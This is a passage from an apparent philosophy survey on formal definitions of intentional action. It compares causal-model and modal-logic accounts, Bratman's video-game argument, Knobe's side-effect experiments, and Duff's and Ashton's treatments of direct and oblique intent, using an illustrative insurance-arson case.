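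Ward and colleagues use a false model to explain the case of Chisholm's nephew, who swerves into a pedestrian without knowing that it is his uncle. In the nephew's model these are two people, and hitting one does nothing to the other, so he does not intentionally cause either death by hitting the pedestrian. This is the right answer, but it treats the swerve as his decision, when he actually decided to drive to his uncle's house. In his model, the drive leads to his uncle's death, and he would have stayed at home if the death had been guaranteed anyway. So if we apply the definition to the drive, he intentionally causes his uncle's death, since the drive also leads to that death in the real world.

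*Passer-by* has the same structure without any loss of control. Let F be 1 if the match sets the garage alight directly. In Bob's model, the match leads to F, F leads to the garage burning, and the fire leads to the payment, and he intentionally causes all three. In fact F is 0, because the match only startles a passer-by, who knocks over the petrol. Using the true model instead would give a worse result, because Bob would count as startling her intentionally, although he didn't know she was there. In that model, the match leads to the fire by startling her. If she were going to be startled anyway, the garage would burn without the match, and keeping the match would be worth 65.

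Both models imply that he intentionally causes the payment. We hesitate to agree because the money reached him by a route he had not planned, but neither model contains that fact. We can see it only by comparing the two models, and the definition uses one at a time.

Some accounts avoid the difficulty by assuming that the models agree. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) represents an agent using two copies of a causal model. The first copy shows what would happen if the agent did nothing. In the second, the agent sets a variable according to how a target variable turns out in the first. For example, someone turns on a heater if the room would otherwise be cold. To find out whether people smoke for pleasure or to get tar in their lungs, we intervene on each in turn and see which intervention changes their behaviour.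 This test resembles the fixed-outcome test, but it does not require the agent to maximise utility or even to be rational.

Compagno and Zennaro object to models with decision and utility variables, such as Ward and colleagues', partly because they think treating an intention as a variable creates a causal loop from the effects of an act back to the act. This objection does not seem to apply to Ward and colleagues' model, because its graphs contain no arrow from utility to decision. The agent chooses by comparing policies, and the graph does not represent that comparison.

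On Compagno and Zennaro's account, Bob drops the match only if the insurer would not otherwise pay. He would therefore never drop it on a night when lightning was going to burn the garage, so his intention could not come true by that kind of accident. This result depends on their assumptions that the agent knows what depends on what and that background conditions stay roughly constant while the agent acts. They note that without the knowledge assumption, the account could cover agents who are wrong about how things work.

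*Passer-by* also raises a problem for treating intention as a matter of degree. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) considers software trained in a model that differs slightly from its real environment, and argues that the software can still show an intention to reach a goal if its policy is close to the best one for reaching it. This makes sense for an agent whose small errors make it slightly less efficient. But it doesn't resolve Bob's case, because dropping the match was an excellent way to get paid, and he was wrong only about how it would work.

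## Can one definition require both that the intention causes the act and that the agent knows it as a means?

The causal models of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues start with Bob's decision and follow its effects. They have no variable for his intention, so they can't represent whether the intention caused the decision. Stit logic can represent his intention and his knowledge, but not a link from the intention to the choice. The candidate definition needs the causal link and the knowledge, and several other formal theories supply parts of them.

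### Commitment to acting knowingly

Cohen and Levesque define an intention as a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until she believes that she has achieved it or never will. They did not want people to count as committed to doing something accidentally or unknowingly, so they built conditions into the content of the goal. An agent intends an act a when she has the persistent goal

DONE((BEL HAPPENS a)?; a)

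The semicolon means "and then", and the question mark tests whether a condition holds at that point. So her goal is to have done *a* immediately after believing that she was about to do it. Bob's slip in *nerves* does not achieve this goal, because he does not expect to drop the match just then. But if he feels his fingers giving way, he may expect it, and the slip then achieves the goal, provided we count it as something he does.

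The definition for outcomes is longer. An agent intends an outcome p when she has the persistent goal of having done some sequence of acts e with p true at the end, where just before e she

- believed that she was about to do something that would end with p true, and
- did not have the goal that e should not end with p true.

The second condition deals with the case of Chisholm's nephew. As his car swerves, he believes he is about to do something that will result in his uncle's death, namely drive to the house and murder him, so he meets the first condition. But in every future he has chosen, he drives on and the swerve does not kill his uncle. In this logic, that means he has the goal that the swerve not kill his uncle, so the death does not fulfil his intention.

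However, "and then" expresses only the order of events. In *lightning*, Bob does what he chose to do and the garage then burns, so by the definition he has achieved the goal, even though his match did not burn the garage. Herzig and Lorini raise a similar objection, using the example of someone who eats breakfast just before sunrise. Under a simplified version of the definition, he can intend the sun to shine, because he acts immediately before it shines.

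Requiring a persistent goal causes other problems. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, reports Singh's objection that under this requirement an agent cannot intend the same act twice in a row. A persistent goal must concern something the agent believes to be false. If Bob has just struck a match, he believes he has struck one, so he cannot intend to strike another straight away. Creel revises the theory by adding an operator for the achievement of expectations. Even without these problems, Cohen and Levesque's definitions would cover only what Bob intends. They do not require his intention to cause anything.

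### From intention to attempt

Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi (2006), in *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action*, place an attempt between the intention and the act. Their central axiom is that an agent attempts an act exactly when she has the goal of attempting it:

Goalᵢ⟨⟨i, α⟩⟩⊤ ↔ ⟨⟨i, α⟩⟩⊤

Here i is the agent, α is the act, and ⟨⟨i, α⟩⟩⊤ means that i attempts α. An attempt succeeds if and only if the act's preconditions hold. For example, a person can raise an arm only if it is neither paralysed nor tied. Someone with a paralysed arm can attempt to raise it without moving at all, while someone whose arm is tied may move it a few centimetres.

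A failed attempt can still have effects. A gunman whose hand is not free cannot pull the trigger, but he may scare his victim by trying. People can also aim to attempt an act without aiming to perform it. In an example that Lorini and colleagues take from Mele, Brett offers Belton fifty dollars to attempt a chess problem, which he need not solve.

The logic gives the right result for *nerves* if Bob has not yet decided to drop the match at that moment. He lacks the goal of attempting it now, so by the axiom he makes no attempt, and the fall of the match is not his act. Keil's version of the climber case is harder because the climber decides to let go at once and only then loses control of his hands. By the axiom he attempts to let go, and if nothing is holding his hands closed, the attempt counts as successful.

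Lorini and colleagues lose the causal link when they turn an informal definition into a formula. Informally, an agent performs a basic action if she intends it and succeeds in it simply *by* attempting it. The formula replaces "by" with "and": she attempts the act, and its preconditions hold. The axiom likewise states only that the goal and the attempt always occur together, not that one causes the other. We could make control of one's hands a precondition of letting go, so that an attempt without that control would fail. But then we would have to know what it is to control one's hands, which the definition was meant to explain.

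Rodenhäuser, in *Intentions in Interaction*, comes closer to combining intention with knowledge. In his logic, an act is available to an agent only if she knows that its preconditions hold and it matches the first step of the plan she already intends to carry out. For example, a boy called Ian can take chocolate from a drawer if he knows it is there and has settled on taking it. But Rodenhäuser assumes, to keep things simple, that agents never make mistakes or depart from their intentions, so a slip like Bob's cannot occur in the logic. The logic also requires Ian to know only that he can perform the act, not what it will achieve.

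### Intentions as causes and as effects

In *Cost and Actual Causation*, Zhou (2017) adds intentions to causal models. He splits every intentional action into an intention and a motion, with an arrow from the intention to the motion. The action causes an outcome only if the intention and the motion both cause it.

In one of his examples, a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is on. Jim turns on the first switch. Karl intends to turn on the second only if the first is off, so he leaves it alone. Without the requirement, Zhou's definition of causation implies that Karl's leaving the switch alone is a cause of the lamp being on. The requirement rules this out, because Karl would have left the switch alone even if he had no such intention.

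Zhou's requirement excludes *lightning*, where the motion does not cause the payment, and *other reason*, where Bob's old intention towards the insurer does not cause the motion. But it does not exclude *nerves*, because Bob's intention makes the match fall and the match burns the garage. The requirement also places no condition on what the agent knows.

In *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, Khan (2022) looks for the causes of intentions themselves. The analysis uses the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a history of actions. An action directly causes an effect if the effect was false before the action, became true with it and stayed true. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made the direct cause possible or helped it produce the effect.

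In Khan's example, a rescue drone plans to reach its destination by way of one location. A controller warns it of a thunderstorm there, then asks it to visit a second location instead, and the drone does so. Khan concludes that the request caused the drone's intention to go to the second location and therefore explains the flight. By his own definitions, though, the warning seems to be the direct cause. In this logic, an agent intends whatever is true on all the paths it has chosen, and once the drone knows about the storm, every remaining way to its destination passes through the second location.

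A separate intention recogniser, which Khan treats as a black box, supplies the step from the intention to the flight, so this step is not part of the causal analysis. In his logic only actions are causes, and an intention is a condition that actions bring about. The requirement that the intention causes the act therefore can't be written in this logic as it stands.

Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, ask what it takes to know the causes of something. In their example, a hacker can corrupt the system that a driverless car uses to avoid collisions when turning, after which any turn damages the car. The car drives to a junction and turns, a hacker attacks it, and it drives to another junction, turns again and ends up damaged. The agent controlling the car does not know whether the system was corrupted at the start. If it wasn't, the hacker and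 the second turn are among the causes of the damage. If it was, the first turn caused the damage and the hacker made no difference. The agent knows that the car is damaged but not why, because knowing the causes requires them to be the same in every situation the agent considers possible.

### The clauses put together

None of these works contains every clause of the candidate definition. The version below is a reconstruction from several of them. Let N be a variable for the agent's intention, A for the act and E for the outcome. M is the true causal model, u is the actual setting, and S is the set of model-setting pairs that the agent cannot rule out. The arrow ⇝ means "is an actual cause of", and [A←a] means "if an intervention sets A to a". An agent intentionally brings about E = e by A = a when

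1. N = n in (M, u), where n is an intention to bring about e,
2. N = n ⇝ A = a in (M, u),
3. [A←a](A = a ⇝ E = e) in every pair in S, and
4. A = a ⇝ E = e in (M, u).

The first clause needs a separate account of what the agent intends, and the fixed-outcome test is one candidate. The second clause comes from the causal theory of action and uses Zhou's variable for the intention. The third puts a causal claim inside a knowledge operator, as Khan and Soutchanski do, but applies the operator before the act instead of afterwards. It takes its set of model-setting pairs from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. The fourth clause resembles Ward and colleagues' theorem about actual causes, but must hold in the true model instead of the agent's own.

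The clauses are consistent, but if we read clause 3 as knowledge in the logician's sense, clause 4 becomes redundant. The actual situation is then always in S, so clause 4 follows from clause 3. The definition also becomes too strict. Suppose Bob has the same information in the original story as in *lightning*. He cannot tell the two situations apart, so the lightning situation is in S even in the original story. His match does not cause the payment in the lightning situation, so clause 3 fails in the original story. By this definition, he does not get the money intentionally, although everything went to plan.

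We can avoid this by letting S contain only the situations the agent treats as possible when deciding. Clause 3 then requires belief instead of knowledge, and clause 4 is no longer redundant. We could also replace "every" with a high enough probability, to allow for agents with doubts. The table uses the belief version and assumes that Bob has no doubts.

| Case and outcome | 1. Bob intends it | 2. Intention causes act | 3. He believes the act will cause it | 4. Act causes it | All four |
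|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, payment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Original, loss of Alice's car | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| *Nerves*, payment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Lightning*, payment | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| *Passer-by*, payment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Other reason*, payment | yes | no | no | yes | no |

This definition handles the lightning case better than Ward and colleagues' definition does. If Bob's fire burns the garage and lightning would have struck it a minute later, his match is still an actual cause of the payment, so he still gets the money intentionally. The model must have separate variables for the fire from the match and the fire from the lightning to represent which one burned the garage.

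*Other reason* fails two clauses, so we need to change the story slightly to show that clause 3 is needed. Suppose Bob goes to his insurer's office because he intends to get money from it. There he reads an article about vegetable plots, and he goes home and burns down the garage to make room for one, still unaware that his policy covers the garage. His intention to get the money is now an actual cause of the fire, and the fire causes the payment. He still does not get the money intentionally, and only clause 3 excludes the case.

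### Linking the cause to the belief

*Nerves* passes because the four clauses require a cause and a belief, without requiring what happens to depend on which act Bob believes in.

Peacocke and Bishop's idea of sensitivity supplies the missing link. Let B be the act that the agent believes to be the means to the end, and let R be a set of alternative acts. The extra clause is

5. [B←a′](A = a′) in (M, u), for every a′ in R.

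In words, if the agent had believed a different act to be the means, they would have done that act instead. Suppose Bob could either drop the match where he stands or throw it into the loft, and he intends whichever act he believes will get him paid. In the original story, he does what he intends. In *nerves*, either plan would frighten him, and the fright would make him drop the match.

| Story | If he believes in dropping it | If he believes in throwing it |
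|---|---|---|
| Original | he drops it | he throws it |
| *Nerves* | it drops | it drops |

Clause 5 therefore excludes *nerves* and keeps the original story. Zhou's models could not distinguish the two stories if the intention variable had only the values "present" and "absent", because in both the match drops if and only if the intention is present. The variable needs a different value for each act Bob might have in mind.

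Clause 5 also helps with the case in which Bob wants both the insurance money and a vegetable plot but acts only for the money. Clause 2 gives the right result if each intention has its own variable and only the one for the money causes the act. Clause 5 lets us test whether only that intention causes it. If Bob had believed that only throwing the match would get him paid, he would have thrown it. If he had believed that only throwing it would clear the ground, he would still have dropped it for the money. Unlike Löhrer and Sehon's test, this one works even if the plot would have been reason enough for the fire, because it leaves both motives in place and changes only a belief about the means.

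But clause 5 as written excludes too much. If Bob had believed that killing Alice was the only way to get the money, he would have done nothing, yet he burns the garage intentionally. So R should contain only acts he is able and willing to do for the end.

A variation on Frankfurt's story about Black raises a different problem. Suppose Black has fitted a device to Bob's hand that will open it if Bob starts to throw the match. Bob intentionally drops the match, and the device never operates, but he would also have dropped it if he had believed he should throw it. We can solve this by holding other facts at their actual values, as the definition of actual cause does. With the device held inactive, Bob would have thrown the match if he had believed he should. This still excludes *nerves*, because Bob is actually frightened in that case, and with his fear held fixed he would still drop the match.

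R must also contain at least one other positive act. If the only alternative is to do nothing, *nerves* passes, because Bob would not have had the plan that frightened him if he had believed that no act would get him paid.

Even with these changes, clause 5 admits some accidents. Suppose Bob holds a lit match in each hand and plans to drop just one. Planning to drop a match makes the hand holding it shake, so whichever match he believes he should drop falls, but he does not drop it intentionally. We can exclude this case by adding to R acts that differ in timing and manner. If Bob had believed that he should count to ten and then lower the match gently, the shaking would not have made him do that.

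Someone could then describe a tremor that matches the agent's plans in those respects too. But the more closely the movement follows what he believes, the less clear it is that he lacks control, and a perfect match resembles the case of the physiologist who copies a patient's nerve impulses. The clause therefore separates ordinary nervousness from action but doesn't specify how much sensitivity is enough.

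### The expected route

*Passer-by* satisfies clause 5 as well as the first four. Bob would have thrown the match if he had believed in throwing it, and nothing goes wrong until after it leaves his hand. To exclude this case, we have to compare the route that he expected with the one that events took. Suppose his plan is a series of events that starts with the act a and finishes with the end e. We can then add

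6. every event in the plan occurs in (M, u), and each is an actual cause of the next.

Zhou gives a related condition for causation in general, which is that a chain of direct causes must lead from the cause to its effect, and the cause must contribute to every event along the chain. Unlike Zhou's condition, clause 6 requires events to follow the route the agent had in mind.

Bob expects the match to set the garage alight directly, the garage to burn and the insurer to pay. In *passer-by* the match does not set the garage alight directly, so clause 6 excludes the payment. We still need clause 4, because the first event in a chain of causes is not always a cause of the last. For example, a falling boulder can make a hiker duck, and ducking can save her life, but the boulder does not cause her to survive.

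The result for *passer-by* depends on how much detail we include in the plan. If the plan is only that the match will burn the garage and the insurer will then pay, both events occur in that order and the case satisfies the definition. If we include too much detail, we exclude people who plainly act intentionally. Pears's gunner thinks his shell flies straight, but it drifts and his gunsight corrects for the drift. If "the shell flies straight" is part of his plan, the definition wrongly implies that he does not hit the target intentionally.

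We could decide what belongs in a plan by asking what the agent relies on, but this test treats Bob's case and the gunner's alike. Bob would have tried something else if he had learned that the match would not set the garage alight directly, so lighting it directly seems to belong in his plan. The gunner would have changed his aim if he had learned only that his shells drift, so their flying straight seems to belong in his. But Bob would still have dropped the match if he had also known what the passer-by was going to do, and the gunner would still have fired as before if he had also known about the sight, so given the full story, neither step seems to belong.

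Pears's own suggestion, that a reliable route can make up for a mismatch with the plan, does distinguish them. We can express it by asking how often the act would still lead to the end in other settings where the expected step fails. The gunner's shell never flies straight, but it regularly hits the target. When Bob's match fails to catch, the garage seldom burns, because there is seldom someone nearby to knock over the petrol. Clause 6 could then excuse a departure from the plan if the end would have followed in most such settings. This also gives a plausible result for the Bob whose policy has lapsed and whose wife has insured the garage without telling him. The money comes from her policy instead of the one he had in mind, but hers would have paid after almost any fire.

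A reliability condition may still count too many acts as intentional. Suppose Bob's brother is secretly watching, determined to make the plan work. If Bob drops a match and it goes out, his brother will light another. Bob's match goes out, and his brother burns the garage. Bob's act reliably leads to the payment, but his brother, not Bob, seems to burn the garage intentionally. Excluding every route through another person's decision would also rule out the original story, since that route includes the insurer's decision to pay. It would work better to exclude only decisions the agent was not counting on. Bob was counting on the insurer to pay, but not on his brother to light a second match.

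## Is a foreseen side-effect brought about intentionally?

The six clauses so far define intentional action only for an outcome that the agent intends. Bob does not intend to burn Alice's car, so by that definition he does not burn it intentionally. Alice might disagree, because Bob knew that his fire would destroy her car and went ahead although he could have spared it.

She could be right even if Bob never intended to burn the car, because whether he intended to burn it and whether he burned it intentionally may be different questions. Formal accounts often treat them as the same question. Broersen, for example, classes side-effects as brought about knowingly but not intentionally, and Ward and colleagues say an agent "intentionally causes" only the outcomes it acts to bring about.

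### Bratman's video games

According to the Simple View, anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. Bratman (1984) argues against this view in *Two Faces of Intention*, using three versions of a video game.

In the first case, a skilled player tries to guide a missile into a target. The game is hard and he doubts he will succeed, but he hits the target in just the way he was trying to. In the second, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. In the third, the games are linked, and both machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit. The player knows this but still plays both games, because that gives him a better chance of hitting one target. He hits target 1. Bratman then argues as follows.

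1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. He tries just as hard to hit target 2, so he intends to hit that too.
4. He knows that he can't hit both, and it is irrational to have intentions that one believes cannot all be carried out.
5. But the player is not irrational, since playing both games is a sensible strategy.
6. So the Simple View is false.

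The fourth step relies on Bratman's idea that intentions are parts of plans. Someone can reasonably want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both. But they can't reasonably intend to do both, because no workable plan could include both.

Ramírez Abarca rejects the first step, holding that the player intentionally hits one of the two targets but not target 1 in particular. Bratman accepts this description for someone who fires a single shot at two targets close together. Bratman's player is different because the sight of target 1 guides one of the player's hands, and he stops aiming at it when he sees he has hit it.

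Another reply is that the player has a good reason to break the rule about consistency, since intending to hit both targets improves his chances of a reward. Bratman answers that the player only needs to *try* to hit each one. A defender of the Simple View could say that trying to hit a target just is acting with the intention of hitting it. Bratman distinguishes the two by the player's other plans. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would give up any intention that conflicted with hitting it, and he doesn't. This is convincing if we understand intentions mainly through plans for the future, as Bratman does, but less convincing if we start, like Anscombe, with what people are already doing. Ezio Di Nucci (2009), in *Simply, false*, examines five published objections to the example, by McCann, Garcia, Sverdlik, Stout and Adams, and argues that they all fail.

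Bratman still thinks that someone who does something intentionally normally has an intention, though not always an intention to do that thing. The player might intend only to try to hit target 1. Bratman suggests that someone does a thing intentionally if they want to do it, intend to try because of that desire, and succeed in the way they were trying to, through their own skill.

Bratman extends the idea to side-effects. A runner intends to run a marathon and believes that it will wear down his sneakers. He doesn't intend to wear them down, because he doesn't look for ways to do so, whereas he does work out how to reach the track by nine. But if the sneakers are a family heirloom and he notices during the race that he is wearing them down, Bratman thinks that he then does so intentionally.

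His explanation is that we say what people intend partly to explain and predict what they will do, whereas we call actions intentional partly to say what people are responsible for. Saying that Bob intended to burn the car would wrongly lead us to expect him to try again if it survived, but saying that he burned it intentionally would not.

### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave each participant in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a side-effect. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The second story replaces "harm"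 with "help", and the environment benefits. Participants then said whether the chairman had harmed, or helped, the environment intentionally.

A second experiment used a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. In one version, his order moves soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, his order moves them out of the line of fire and saves them. The table shows the share of participants who called the side-effect intentional.

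| Story | Participants | Harmful side-effect | Helpful side-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant | 42 | 77% | 30% |

The samples were small, but the differences were large and statistically significant. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the later research, lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups.

The results led Knobe to withdraw a conclusion he and Malle had reached in 1997, that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. These results alone do not refute the Simple View, because Knobe did not ask whether the chairman *intended* to harm the environment. Knobe also allows that philosophers might have good reason to call an effect unintentional even if most people call it intentional.

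### Why harm and help differ

Knobe suggests that moral judgement affects how people apply the concept of intentional action. Participants also rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the agent deserved. Across the two experiments, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave higher ratings were more likely to call the side-effect intentional (r = 0.53). This correlation is weak evidence that one judgement causes the other, because it combines both versions of the stories, and the switch from help to harm could have affected each judgement separately. The contrast between two nearly identical stories is better evidence. Lanteri found a similar contrast when the company chief did not know what his product would do to the environment, so foresight alone can't easily explain it.

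If Knobe is right, a definition of intentional action needs to include how good or bad the outcome is. The agent's own utilities don't capture this, because the chairman gives no weight to the environment in either story. The definition would also need the values of whoever is judging him. Two people could then agree on everything the chairman believed and wanted and still disagree about whether he harmed the environment intentionally.

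Others think the results reflect what people are willing to say, not what they believe. As Knobe notes in a later reply, Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accept his findings about ordinary language but doubt what they show about the concept of intentional action. In their view, people avoid saying that the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally because that would suggest he was not to blame.

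Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, borrows Searle's example that "Pat is sober today" is true but misleading if Pat is always sober. Similarly, it sounds odd to say that someone who crosses a snowy lawn marks the snow intentionally. Perhaps he does, and the remark sounds odd only because there is no point in making it.

A pragmatic explanation would keep the definition of intentional action and add a theory of conversation, but we would still have to decide which answers were literally true. Adams and Steadman's explanation suggests that neither side-effect was intentional, and that people say the harm was intentional to blame the chairman. The explanation of the snow suggests that both side-effects were intentional, and that people don't bother to say so about the help. The second explanation is hard to apply to Knobe's participants, because they were asked directly and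 so had a reason to say "yes" even if the fact was of little interest.

A third explanation is that the chairman's attitude differs between the stories, even though his words hardly change. When he ignores the harm, he goes ahead despite a reason to stop, but the benefit gives him no such reason. Bratman's example of the runner supports this, because wearing out one's own heirloom sneakers is not immoral, yet it seems intentional when the runner cares about them and notices the damage.

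This would be easy to add to a causal model if the reason had to matter to the agent. We could say that people bring about a side-effect intentionally if they foresee it and it lowers their own utility. Bob's utility falls by 5 if Alice's car burns, so he would count as burning it intentionally. But the chairman would not count as harming the environment intentionally, because he does not care about it. Nor would Bob count as burning the car intentionally if he became callous enough not to mind. To avoid these results, we have to count reasons that the agent *ought* to care about, which again requires a standard that does not come from the agent.

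### What people have to answer for

Duff accepts this consequence. He described the difference between harm and help before Knobe measured it. In his example, an employer opens a factory in an area of high unemployment just because labour is cheap there. The employer knows this will benefit the unemployed but does not benefit them intentionally. If the foreseen effect had been harmful, the employer would have brought it about intentionally.

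For Duff, calling an effect intentional means that the agent can be asked to explain or justify it. People must answer for the effects they act in order to produce, and for foreseen effects that give a reason against acting. They need not answer for other foreseen effects. Someone who walks across a snowy lawn, knowing they will leave footprints, does not leave them intentionally unless there is a reason to keep the snow untouched.

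This makes some disagreements about intentional action disagreements about responsibility. Suppose an examiner fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will end the student's career. Someone who thinks examiners should consider careers will say that he ended her career intentionally, even if he was right to fail the thesis. The examiner may reply that his job is only to judge the work, so her career was not his concern. Both can agree that he foresaw the effect and did not aim at it.

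On Duff's account, Bob burns the car intentionally, because the damage to Alice's property is a reason not to start the fire. Bob still does not intend to burn it. We can therefore keep the earlier definition for outcomes that agents act to bring about and add a separate condition for side-effects. To apply that condition, we need a list of the reasons that count, and a causal model of Bob's beliefs and preferences does not include one.

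### Direct and oblique intent

Criminal law can supply such a list, because the definition of each offence specifies which harms matter. A court then has to decide how the defendant's mind must be related to the harm. Jeremy Bentham introduced the distinction between direct and oblique intent. He held that a consequence is directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was one of the "links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when the person thought it likely but the prospect was not one of those links. Bentham's account of direct intent is thus causal, like Davidson's account of acting for a reason.

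Duff tests whether an agent intends an effect by asking whether the action would have failed without it. In one of his cases, Mrs Hyam set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town. The plan would have failed if the house had not caught fire or if Mrs Booth had not been frightened, but not if everyone had escaped unhurt. By this test, Mrs Hyam did not intend death or injury, although she foresaw them as likely.

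Duff's test has to use the agent's beliefs at the time. Suppose a man writes to Pat, pretending to be a poor widow, and asks for money. Pat sees through the letter but sends the money anyway, so he gets what he wanted without deceiving her. By Duff's test he still intended to deceive her, because when he wrote the letter he believed that the plan would fail unless she was deceived.

Duff's failure test gives the same result for Bob as the fixed-outcome test, in which we check whether he would still have wanted the fire if an outcome were going to happen anyway. His plan fails if the garage survives or the insurer doesn't pay, but not if the car survives. Duff's test has the advantage of not requiring utilities. However, what counts as failure depends on what the agent is aiming at, so the test helps us recognise aims but doesn't define them.

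In English murder cases, a jury may find the necessary intention even without direct intent, when the defendant was not aiming to kill or seriously injure anyone. Under the direction from *R v Woollin*, which Ashton quotes, the jury must be sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from what the defendant did, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he realised this. A defendant who wrongly thought his act was harmless does not meet the second condition, however obvious the danger was.

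Duff doubts that an agent who foresees an effect as less than certain is always merely reckless. Someone who thinks his bomb will probably kill people can hardly call their deaths bad luck, even if he hoped nobody would die. But he might have refused to use the bomb if he had been certain that it would kill. Duff leaves open whether such an agent is merely reckless. On his account, an agent foresees an effect as certain when he would be amazed if it did not happen.

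### Ashton's definitions

Ashton wants definitions that courts and programmers could apply to software, but he takes them from the law on human defendants. He requires that the agent be able to choose between acts and predict their results, and that it prefer some results to others. A definition of intent should then meet several conditions, including these:

- The agent must actually do something, since merely wishing for a result is not enough.
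- The agent must foresee the result as an effect of the act, judged by its own beliefs when it acts.
- A directly intended result need not be likely, and it need not occur.
- Anyone who directly intends a result also directly intends the necessary means to it.
- Side-effects can be obliquely intended if they are extremely likely.
- Intending to do something later requires a commitment to doing it, not just a possible plan.

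Bratman would question Ashton's condition about means. A skilled basketball player who intends to take a jump shot may know that he has to stop on his left foot but not separately intend to. He can still stop on that foot intentionally, especially if it is injured and he notices what he is doing. Ashton's condition is more plausible when the means is a separate step, such as burning a garage to collect the insurance.

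Ashton's definition of direct intent has a more serious problem, which is that an agent can meet it without aiming at the result. The definition requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, and could foresee causing it. The agent must also either aim at the result or have had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Ashton includes the second option because courts can't observe a defendant's aims directly. If someone fires a gun at another person's head, a court will infer that he meant harm.

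But Bob could also have kept the match in his pocket, which was less likely to burn the car, so by this definition he directly intends to burn it. The definition also implies that a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance directly intends the passengers' deaths, although Ashton uses that case to illustrate oblique intent. Even an ordinary driver would directly intend to hit a pedestrian, because staying at home would have made an accident less likely and the definition doesn't require a directly intended result to be likely. It would be better for the definition to require an aim and treat the available alternatives as evidence of it.

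For oblique intent, Ashton adds a definition to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal models. Suppose an agent intends to bring about an outcome y by an act a. The agent obliquely intends a separate outcome x if, for some threshold C between 0 and 1, at least one of these conditions holds by the agent's own estimate:

1. the probability that x occurs if the agent does a is greater than C, or
2. the probability that x occurs if the agent does a *and y comes about* is greater than C.

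The second condition covers plans that will probably fail. In Ashton's example, the bomb on the plane has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, but the passengers are certain to die if the owner's plan works. Without the second condition, he could defend himself by pointing out that the bomb was unlikely to explode.

We can apply the definition to Alice's car with a threshold of 0.95. Suppose the garage is damp, so Bob's match has only a 40% chance of setting it alight. If the garage burns, the insurer pays and the car has a 98% chance of burning. Dropping the match still has an expected utility of about 26, so Bob drops it. The chance that the car burns is 0.4 × 0.98, or about 39%, which is too low for the first condition. But if his plan succeeds, the chance is 98%, so he obliquely intends to burn the car.

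| Chance that the match starts a fire | Chance that a fire burns the car | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Obliquely intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% | yes |
| 40% | 98% | 39% | 98% | yes |
| 40% | 60% | 24% | 60% | no |

In the last row, Alice has parked further away, and Bob is at most reckless. The result in the second row depends on the threshold C. If C were 0.99, Bob would not obliquely intend to burn the car, and the phrase "virtual certainty" is too vague to determine C.

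The causal-model version of the definition also lacks a causal condition. Under it, Bob obliquely intends a nearby church clock to strike midnight if the clock is certain to strike and the model includes it. Ashton's version in words avoids this by requiring the act, or the act together with the intended result, to cause the side-effect. We could add the same requirement to the model using the definition of an actual cause.

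Even with that correction, oblique intent differs from bringing something about intentionally. The chairman obliquely intends both the harm to the environment in one story and the help in the other, because the definition does not depend on whether an outcome is good or bad. This matters little in criminal law, where the offence already specifies a harm. But as a general definition of intentional action, oblique intent would conflict with what most of Knobe's participants said about the helpful chairman.

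### Double effect and redescription

Even if Bob burns the car intentionally, whether he also intended to burn it matters under the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas. According to the doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side-effect of pursuing a great enough good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. Duff draws a similar distinction for bombing in war. A pilot who aims at a munitions factory can deny that he intends to kill the people living nearby, even if he is sure that some bombs will miss, but a pilot who bombs the whole town to destroy the factory cannot deny it.

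The doctrine is of little use if people can redescribe their means to exclude the harm. Duff imagines someone who beheads Pat to test a new guillotine and says he intended only to cut off her head, not to kill her. If she somehow survived, his test of the guillotine would still have succeeded, so by the failure test he did not intend her death.

Duff replies that some effects are inseparable from what the agent intends. Someone who intends to hide a corpse also intends to prevent its burial, because if the burial took place, he would have failed to hide it. Here one description logically implies the other. Whether being beheaded *logically* implies being dead is less clear, but anyone who intends the first plainly intends the second. Duff therefore considers a looser test, under which two effects are inseparable if one could not possibly occur without the other, though he admits he is uncertain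 about it.

A causal model can block some attempts to redescribe an intended effect as a side-effect. Bob might say that he only needed the insurer's inspector to see a ruin, and that burning the garage was a side-effect. We can add a variable for what the inspector sees, but its value still depends on whether the garage burns, so by the fixed-outcome test Bob still intends to burn it.

The guillotine case is different because the success of the test depends on the cut, not on the death that follows. As with the man on the looped trolley track, the executioner intends the death only if one variable covers both events. We could decide whether it does by using Duff's looser criterion, which separates two outcomes only if one could occur without the other. Pat's beheading and her death would then share a variable.

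But what is possible depends on which facts we hold fixed. Duff thinks that someone who blows up a plane in mid-air intends to kill the passengers, since destroying a plane includes destroying its contents. The plane could have been empty, so he reaches this verdict only by holding fixed that the passengers are on board. If we also hold fixed that Alice's car is parked beside the garage, and that a fire there is certain to reach it, then the garage can't burn without the car. Bob would then intend to burn the car, and the distinction between means and side-effects would disappear in the case it was meant to explain.

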